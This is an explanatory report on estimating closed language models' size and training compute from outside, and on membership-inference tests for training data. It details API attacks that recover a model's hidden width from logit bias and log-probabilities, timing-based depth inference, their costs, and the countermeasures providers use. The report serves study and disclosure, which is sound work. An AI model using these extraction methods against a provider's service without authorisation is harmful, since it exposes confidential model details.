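Width alone does not determine parameter count. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo has a similar number of active parameters. If GPT-3.5 Turbo is a mixture-of-experts model, its total parameter count could be much higher.

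Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the method before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs. The paper describes several defenses. A provider can remove logit bias entirely, or refuse requests that combine it with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A provider can also make the model's width appear larger by adding small random components to the last layer. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 this way, so even a clean measurement could be wrong if the provider has disguised the width.

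### NightVision

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced NightVision, a method that needs no logit bias. It assumes that the API returns one log-probability at each step, for the token the model chose, and that the tester can time the response.

To measure the width, the tester still has to fill in a table of prompts and tokens like the one above, but can now see a token's score only when the model outputs that token. Ellis and colleagues therefore looked for prompts that spread the probability over many possible next tokens. Strings of five random characters, drawn from sets such as Braille, emoji and Arabic, worked well. Ellis and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to 2. For one such prompt, this reduced the combined probability of the 100 most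 likely tokens from 68% to 14%.

They sampled each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times. They then discarded the prompts and tokens with the most gaps until they had a complete table, in which the model had chosen every remaining token at least once for every remaining prompt. The table needs more tokens than the model's width. Because the table's spectrum doesn't drop sharply, an algorithm estimates the width from where the curve bends and rounds it up to a multiple of 128.

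The number of layers, L, comes from the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the reply. The model has to process the whole prompt during this delay, and attention compares the prompt's tokens with one another, so for long prompts the work in each layer grows with the square of the prompt's length ℓ:

time ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

Ellis and colleagues found β and α by timing open models with known dimensions, then solved the equation for the unknown model's L. With a vocabulary of V tokens, and leaving out a negligible term, their default formula for the parameter count is

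P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, from which the formula correctly gives 8.03 billion parameters. The formula works less well for a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and a width of 2,048, for which the formula gives 3.2 billion. That is close to its 3.4 billion active parameters but only about a tenth of its 30.5 billion total. Unless the tester knows how many experts a model has, the estimate is closer to its active size, whereas memory tests mainly reflect its total size.

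Across 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exact, and 12 were within 10%. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, but the hardest dense models had errors between 49% and 64%. Llama 3.1 8B was one of these, and even a million samples per prompt were too few to show its full width.

For models above 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count averaged about 53%, but this assumes the tester already knows the true width. When Ellis and colleagues used their own width estimates, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The depth error was lower with estimated widths than with true widths, for no obvious reason, so neither set of averages should be taken as precise. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count often exceeded 100%.

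### What NightVision would cost

NightVision needs between 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens per model, with a median of about 400 billion. Ellis and colleagues estimate that this costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack. At roughly 40 tokens per request, the median is about 10 billion requests, each returning one token.

*Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, by Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, lists GPT-5.4's prices as $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash's as $0.50 and $3. At these prices, the test would cost about $1.1 million on GPT-5.4 and about $225,000 on Gemini 3 Flash. About three quarters of the tokens are standing instructions sent with every request, so the test would cost less with a provider that doesn't charge for these. Even at 1,000 requests a second, the test would take nearly four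 months, and a provider would surely notice billions of requests made of random characters.

A frontier model would probably cost more to test, because wider models need larger tables. The largest model in the study had 30 billion parameters, and none had a width above 4,096. By comparison, Li's memory test needs only 1,400 questions.

Timing is much cheaper, at about 10 million tokens, or $25 at GPT-5.4's input price. However, the researchers sent requests one at a time to models on hardware they controlled. They transferred the calibration between two types of Nvidia chip with little loss of accuracy, but they haven't tested the method in varied serving environments. A commercial service may split a model across many chips and process a prompt alongside other users' requests. The formula also doesn't fit some newer model designs. In the Qwen3.5 models, for instance, only some layers do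 work that grows with the square of the prompt's length.

### Price and generation speed

Analysts also estimate size from how fast a service generates text and how much it charges. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory and do the arithmetic for every request they are handling together, known as a batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per token for a dense model on a single chip as the larger of two quantities:

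time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

Here N is the parameter count, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip can read per second, b the number of requests in the batch, and C the operations the chip can do per second. Dividing the result by b gives the chip time per token, which largely determines the cost.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes each takes up 140 billion bytes. A chip that reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second needs 0.04 seconds to read them, so it can generate at most 25 tokens a second for each user. An outsider who observes 25 tokens a second could work backward to 70 billion parameters. But if the provider stores each parameter in 1 byte, the same speed implies 140 billion. If the provider uses 2 bytes but splits the model across eight chips, the speed implies up to 560 billion, ignoring the time the chips spend communicating.

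Batch size is another unknown. Several companies sell a "fast mode" that generates text about 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a blog's notes on a lecture about serving costs, attributes this mainly to batch size. Size estimates based on speed or price alone would therefore differ between the two modes, even if both ran the same model. Providers can also use speculative decoding, in which a process that uses less compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that the results of its own calculations depend on such settings and that outsiders know little about the architecture of closed frontier models.

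The approach works fairly well when the model and hardware are known. Erdil compared a version of the calculation for several chips with the fastest services running Llama 3 8B and 70B on Nvidia hardware. The services' speeds were within a factor of two of the predicted maximum, and their prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of the chips.

Estimates for closed models depend as much on the provider's profit margin as on the hardware. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, based on its speed of 100 to 150 tokens a second and its price of $10 per million output tokens. He assumed that a chip cost $3 an hour and that GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had not published, had 1.8 trillion parameters. He thought the result could easily be off by a factor of two.

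He estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters, although he calculated that Anthropic might be able to run a model as large as GPT-4, more than four times that size, at the same speed and price if it made no profit. He chose the lower figure mainly because he assumed that Anthropic charged a substantial markup, and partly because the model stayed fast on long prompts.

Premoli and colleagues fitted parameter counts directly to API prices, without the hardware calculation. Price explained only about half of the variation in size. They estimated 46 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 14 to 150 trillion, whereas Li's memory test gives 1.6 trillion. Because they fitted each year separately, they estimated 74 trillion for GPT-5.2 and 11 trillion for GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 costs more per input token. They estimated about 145,000 trillion for the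 expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, which they acknowledged was probably wrong.

### What a provider can switch off

None of these methods works from ordinary text replies alone. Carlini and colleagues found a version that needs no log-probabilities, but it still requires logit bias, because the tester adjusts a token's bias until the model outputs it. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full outputs once a provider removes logit bias.

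| Method | What it needs besides text | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Width, 2024 | Logit bias, usually with log-probabilities | Withdraw logit bias |
| Width, NightVision | The chosen token's log-probability | Withhold log-probabilities |
| Depth, NightVision | Time to first token and an estimate of width | Add delays |
| Size from price and speed | Prices, generation speed and assumptions about hardware and profit | Change prices, batching or hardware |

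Some providers have blocked NightVision's width measurement on their leading models. The reseller guide CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra 一覽* reports that OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings when using GPT-6 Astra. The documentation for Kimi, a family of Chinese models, lists kimi-k2.6's temperature as fixed, which would make NightVision more expensive even if log-probabilities were available. The method may still be possible on other services, since some endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tested returned log-probabilities.

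A provider cannot withhold response times, but it can make them less informative by adding random delays, which slows the service. Response times are also harder to interpret for reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's reasoning effort ranges from low to max, with no setting that turns reasoning off. The delay before its first visible word can therefore include time spent generating hidden reasoning of unknown length, as well as time spent reading the prompt.

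## Estimating training compute from capability

A provider can stop returning log-probabilities, but its customers can still see how well its model performs. Benchmark scores exist for almost every major model, and analysts often use them to estimate training compute. Models trained with more compute usually score higher, so a high score suggests a large training run.

Estimating training compute from capability works fairly well for a series of models that one developer trained in the same way at different scales. It works much less well across developers and years, because the compute needed to reach a given score depends on the developer's algorithms and data. Outsiders could do little to check these estimates for closed models until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from their own training programs.

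### Combining many benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark only separates models that find it neither too easy nor too hard. Weak models all score close to zero and strong ones all score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, get around this by giving each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, much as chess sites rate both players and puzzles. The expected score is

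score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The fit can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks used for each. Epoch AI maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the frontier score rises by more than ten points a year.

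The estimate is least reliable when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. With a slope of 1, moving from 50% to 51% raises a model's estimated capability by 0.04 units, while moving from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70. A few mislabeled questions could therefore change the result for a very strong model, unless the fit also includes harder benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number oversimplifies what a model can do, that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and that scores depend on how the tester runs the model.

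### Converting capability into compute

Compute does not appear in the index equation, so an investigator needs a second equation to get from capability to FLOP. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed one in 2024 under the name of observational scaling laws. Earlier researchers had trained new models at several scales to see how performance changed. Ruan and colleagues instead took the benchmark results of roughly 100 public models and assumed that each family, meaning models of different sizes built to the same recipe, follows its own straight line:

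capability = θ × log₁₀(C) + ν

C is training compute. θ is the gain in capability from each tenfold increase in compute, and ν sets the family's starting level. Together, θ and ν describe how efficiently a developer turns compute into capability. Turning the equation around gives

log₁₀(C) = (capability − ν) / θ

Suppose a family of open models gains 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute and scores 100 at 10²⁴ FLOP. A closed model scores 120. If its developer were equally efficient, training would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer's methods need only a sixth as much compute for the same result, training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The score alone can't distinguish these cases. To fit θ and ν for the closed family, an outsider would need to know the compute used to train several of its models, which is what the outsider is trying to estimate.

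The factor of six in this example is realistic, since Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. An investigator who compares a new model with an open one released a year earlier, and doesn't correct for this, would overestimate the new model's compute about sixfold. If the open model were two years older, the error would be about a factor of 36.

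Correcting for the average rate helps only if the developer is average. The rate is also partly based on guesses, because many frontier models are closed and their available compute figures are outside estimates. Using the rate to estimate a closed model's compute will therefore partly repeat the assumptions used to calculate the rate.

Efficiency also changes as models grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵ FLOP. An investigator who measured the advantage on small models and applied it to a large one would overestimate the large model's compute by a factor of about 3.6.

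Developers' progress also speeds up at different times. A late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, separates the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later. Many others credit the later speed-up to AI agents that help with research. Under either explanation, a single yearly correction for better algorithms would have been wrong for at least one of the two companies during 2025.

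Compute estimates also depend on the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around when reasoning models appeared, but the fourth, built from a coding test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. An analyst estimating compute from WeirdML V2 would have seen steady growth instead of the surge suggested by the other three measures.

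### Several amounts of compute for one model

Even an investigator who knew a developer's efficiency would have to decide which compute to count. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain a base model and another 10²⁵ to turn it into a reasoning model with reinforcement learning. The company then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small student model from scratch on the reasoning model's answers.

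| What the count includes | Reasoning model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Final run and base model | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Final run, base model and teacher | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

The student's figure changes by a factor of 26, not counting the compute needed to generate the answers. All the entries are correct. The student's capability reflects the teacher's training as well as its own, so an estimate based on capability will tend to exceed the compute of the student's own run. If the company reuses a base model for five products, adding up the full figure for each product would count the same pretraining run five times.

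Reuse of this kind seems to be common. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* argues that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, and that the company keeps secret which models were built from which. It lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as base models, and describes reasoning models such as o1 as base models that were trained further. A model with a new name and a higher score may therefore not come from a new pretraining run.

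### The loss figures of late 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's successive base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures, for which loss could serve as a yardstick. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the same kind of data on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss measures the pretrained model and doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

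The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). It is also called log-perplexity. If a model gives the right token a probability of 40%, −ln(p) for that token is 0.92. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, drawn from the company's own code, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

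*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives losses for many later models, along with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
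| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so a Claude model with a loss of 0.279 doesn't necessarily predict text better than a GPT model with a loss of 0.904. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable.

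GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Frontier models gain 16.6 points a year on the public version, so if the two versions have similar scales, the difference equals more than a year of progress. We would expect such similar losses if OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o's base model or a similar one. In that case, pretraining compute explains almost none of the difference in scores, and the gain came from reinforcement learning and letting the model reason before it answers.

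GPT-4.5 is an even harder case for the inference because it has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a commentator's analysis of the data, describes GPT-4.5 as an exception because it was larger, in a period when OpenAI otherwise improved its models almost entirely after pretraining. An analyst who ranked these models by capability would conclude that o3 took more compute than GPT-4.5. That is probably wrong, unless OpenAI used enough compute on reinforcement learning for o3 to make up the difference.

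Anthropic's data contain a smaller reversal. 机器之心 reports that Opus 5.5 had a higher loss than an internal model from August 2026 (0.243 versus 0.238) but also a higher score (177.4 versus 175.8). The score difference is so small that it may be noise. The three Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 are clearer evidence, since all had a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

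Over longer periods, capability does rise as loss falls. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower loss than GPT-4o and a far higher score, and the same is true of Fable 5.2 and the Sonnet models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A linear formula using the base model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in their Epoch scores.

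At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points with each later year of release (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of their progress (52%) came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Results for single developers differed more from the headline figure, although it stayed within their error bars.

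None of these data include compute. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. A developer can lower the loss by using more compute or by improving the data and model design, so an outsider who knew the loss would still need the efficiency term to estimate compute. Outsiders normally can't measure a closed model's loss, because the service offers a version that has had further training and often returns no log-probabilities.

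### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year for the three years until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how the trend is fitted.

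If a fall in loss required a proportional increase in compute, the change would imply an enormous jump in spending. Several other explanations imply that OpenAI used very different amounts of compute.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research in one model in about March 2026, and used the chips it had acquired in the meantime for a series of larger runs. gw treats this as the default explanation. It fits both the timing and the flat stretch before 2026. thezvi points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On this account, more compute and better methods arrived together, and an outsider can't tell from the curve how much each contributed.

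AI systems may also have sped up the research that makes pretraining more efficient. thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, loss could have fallen quickly with a comparatively small increase in compute per run.

The measurement method could explain part of the change. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi worries that the published figures may not be adjusted for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the average loss per token would rise even if the model had not become worse. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The test set is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact.

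Ord also points out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code. Ivanov's results count somewhat against this objection. He measured the loss of open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of text made little difference to his conclusion. But he didn't test OpenAI's models, and a company that changed its training mix sharply in 2026 could still have lowered its models' loss more on code than on other text.

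Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell by another 0.025 in the seven months to the internal model of November, or about 0.043 a year. By this rough calculation, the rate doubled. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that METR also found an acceleration at Anthropic, but a less distinct one, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports the idea that OpenAI had a backlog to work through, but doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up as well.

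Capability indices show no break at the same point. METR staff proposed a reason in a research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering, and improvement in this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The Epoch index and METR's own index both let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's scores could therefore have risen mainly through better use of output tokens before 2026 and through better pretraining afterward, with no visible change in the overall trend.

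The note presents this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis does fit the table above, where o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. If it is right, someone who followed only the capability index would have missed an abrupt change in OpenAI's pretraining.

### Estimating compute from size and data

The alternative is to estimate the inputs to the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. For a closed mixture-of-experts model, this means estimating the total number of parameters, the share active for each token, and the number of training tokens.

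GPT-5.5 is a convenient example. The band from Li's memory test puts its total size between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters. For the active share, suppose a range from 1/30 to 1/5, and for the training data, 10 to 100 trillion tokens. These last two ranges are illustrative, not measurements of GPT-5.5. Combining all the lowest values gives

6 × (1.5 × 10¹² / 30) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and combining all the highest gives

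6 × (15.1 × 10¹² / 5) × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The second figure is about 600 times the first. But the three estimates are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so a typical error is more useful. The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale are 4.8 trillion parameters, a share of about 1/12 and 32 trillion tokens, which together give 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Input | Range | Factor either side of the middle | Log₁₀ of the factor |
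|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| Active share (illustrative) | 1/30 to 1/5 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Training tokens (illustrative) | 10 to 100 trillion | 3.2 | 0.50 |

If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

√(0.50² + 0.39² + 0.50²) ≈ 0.81

10 to the power of 0.81 is about 6.4, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 6 either way, giving a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If we treat this range as a 90% interval with normally distributed errors in the logarithm, the probability that training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that some laws use, is about 40%.

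If OpenAI disclosed GPT-5.5's total parameter count, the uncertainty in its estimated training compute would fall only from a factor of 6.4 to a factor of 4.3, because the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens would still be unknown.

Assuming that the errors are independent may also make the range too narrow. A developer with a large budget may increase both model size and the amount of data, in which case the errors reinforce each other and widen the range, at worst back to a factor of 25 either way. If the developer had a fixed budget, a larger model would leave less compute for data, and the errors would partly cancel.

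The illustrative ranges aren't especially wide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 1/33 of its parameters for each token and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about 1/35, so both fall just outside the assumed range for the active share. Reinforcement learning would also add to the total.

An error of a factor of six either way is about as large as the error from misjudging the developer's algorithms by a year either way, so estimating compute from size and data is not clearly more precise than estimating it from capability. Its advantage is that size and data are concrete quantities that a leak, a disclosure or a better test could reveal, whereas nobody can calculate efficiency without first knowing the compute.

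### Anthropic's disclosure

Also on December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many considerably less. Outsiders rarely get such a figure to compare their estimates with. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the figure to Kaplan instead.

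According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which cites a follow-up post by McCandlish, the figure includes reinforcement learning. This removes one common ambiguity, but McCandlish said "most" and didn't name the models. In a reply, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov says he thinks the statement probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5, but that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP.

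If Nesov is right, Claude Opus 4.6 provides a test of two size estimates that outsiders made before the disclosure. Li based one on the memory test, and Premoli and colleagues based the other on the API price. With the same middle values for active share and tokens as in the GPT-5.5 example, the two estimates correspond to the following amounts of compute.

| Source of the size estimate | Total parameters | Implied training compute |
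|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 1.6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| API price | 46 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The memory-test estimate is well under the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the price-based estimate is seven times over it. The disclosure therefore counts against the price-based estimate, although a very small active share and a short training run could just bring that estimate under the limit. The disclosure only weakly supports the memory test. With a factor of 6 either way, the memory-test estimate ranges from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would have been compatible with a disclosure on either side of the limit.

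A company's spending is also a poor guide to how much compute it used to train a model. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $210 million, or 2% of the quarter's spending. Most of the money must have gone to other things, such as serving customers, experiments and other training runs. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan stresses compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though the total for a single run no longer indicates how capable the model is.

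Kaplan goes further and suggests that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run. Capability would then rise without an increase in compute per run. If efficiency continued to improve sixfold a year, an analyst who applied a 2026 calibration to a 2028 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would estimate 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

McCandlish argues from this that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. But he concedes that Anthropic can't see their training figures, so it has to guess at their efficiency.

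## Testing whether particular data were in the training set

Authors and publishers usually want to know whether a particular book or article was in a model's training data. Outsiders usually can't tell for a single ordinary document, but the evidence can be strong for a large collection of documents or for a book that the model can recite.

### The main statistics

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined the basic problem as determining whether a given record was in a model's training set, with black-box access to the model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes this as a game. A challenger picks a text from either the training set or the wider population of similar texts. The tester then queries the model and answers "member" or "non-member".

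The simplest statistic is the model's loss on the text, calculated the same way as pretraining loss. The tester flags the text as a member if the loss is below a threshold. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so members should tend to have lower losses than similar texts the model hasn't seen. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model hasn't seen them. Several variants try to correct for this using only the target model. The zlib ratio compares the loss with how far a standard program can compress the text, and Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20%.

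A stronger correction uses a reference model, ideally one that resembles the target but never saw the text:

score = loss under the reference model − loss under the target model

Suppose a nursery rhyme has a loss of 0.50 under both models, while an obscure blog post has a loss of 3.10 under the reference model and 3.00 under the target. A threshold on the target's loss alone would flag the rhyme. The reference score, which is the reference model's loss minus the target's, is 0 for the rhyme and 0.10 for the post, correctly ranking the post as more likely to have been in the training set.

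The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, goes further. The tester trains many models with the text and many without it, records the loss in each group, and computes

Λ = p(observed loss, if trained with the text) / p(observed loss, if trained without it)

A ratio of 10 means that the observed loss is ten times as probable if the text was in the training data as if it was not. According to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), the attack requires a substantial number of extra models and detailed knowledge of the target's architecture and training settings. Outsiders have neither for a closed frontier model.

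All these statistics require the log-probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. An interface that lists only the 20 most likely next tokens is not enough if the text's actual next token isn't among them, and many closed models return no log-probabilities at all. Some tests need only the text that a model generates. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, mentions one by Song and Shmatikov that doesn't use the model's confidence values to detect whether it was trained on a particular user's texts. The main text-only method is extraction, in which the tester gets the model to reproduce the text being tested.

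### Why early successes misled

To measure how well a test works, researchers need texts known to be in the training data and texts known not to be. Developers of large models rarely disclose which texts they used, so researchers have often inferred it from dates. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, counted Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as in the training data and pages about events after the start of 2023 as outside it. A test could therefore score well just by distinguishing old events from new ones.

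Michael Duan and colleagues suspected in 2024 that some tests were doing this. They built sets of Wikipedia and arXiv texts with different time gaps between members and non-members, and found that the tests did better as the gap widened. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then showed how widespread the problem was. They wrote simple classifiers that looked only at the texts and never queried a model. On all eight published test sets they examined, these classifiers beat the best reported attack. Four of the results were:

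| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one later month | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |

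For the arXiv set, the classifier labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. Narrowing the date gap to a month didn't fully solve the problem. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline.

The published attacks may still have detected some membership, but their reported scores cannot show that they did, because these results show that the same scores were possible without any information from the model.

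### Experiments with known training data

Researchers can avoid the problem by training the models themselves and choosing the members at random. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues did this with LiRA in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web texts. Each text was therefore in the training data of some models but not others. They used 128 reference models for each attack, because doubling this to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

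For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to their size, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. The test worked better after more passes over the data. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. LiRA is far stronger than any test an outsider could run against a closed model, so these figures are discouraging.

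Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a still more realistic experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has published the model's training data and their exact order. The researchers repeated the model's official 50-billion-token mid-training stage but replaced a small part of the data. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The model from the institute's original run, which differed only in the replaced data, served as the reference.

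The main comparison used 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. A single exposure raised the average log-probability by 0.022 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gain varied so much between documents that the test could rarely identify an individual member. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the test identified only 3.8% of the members. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%.

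The result depends heavily on the reference model. The table's last column gives the number of matched pairs the tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting that the model was trained on a whole collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, identical except for the replaced data | 0.767 | 13 |
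| Another official run on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
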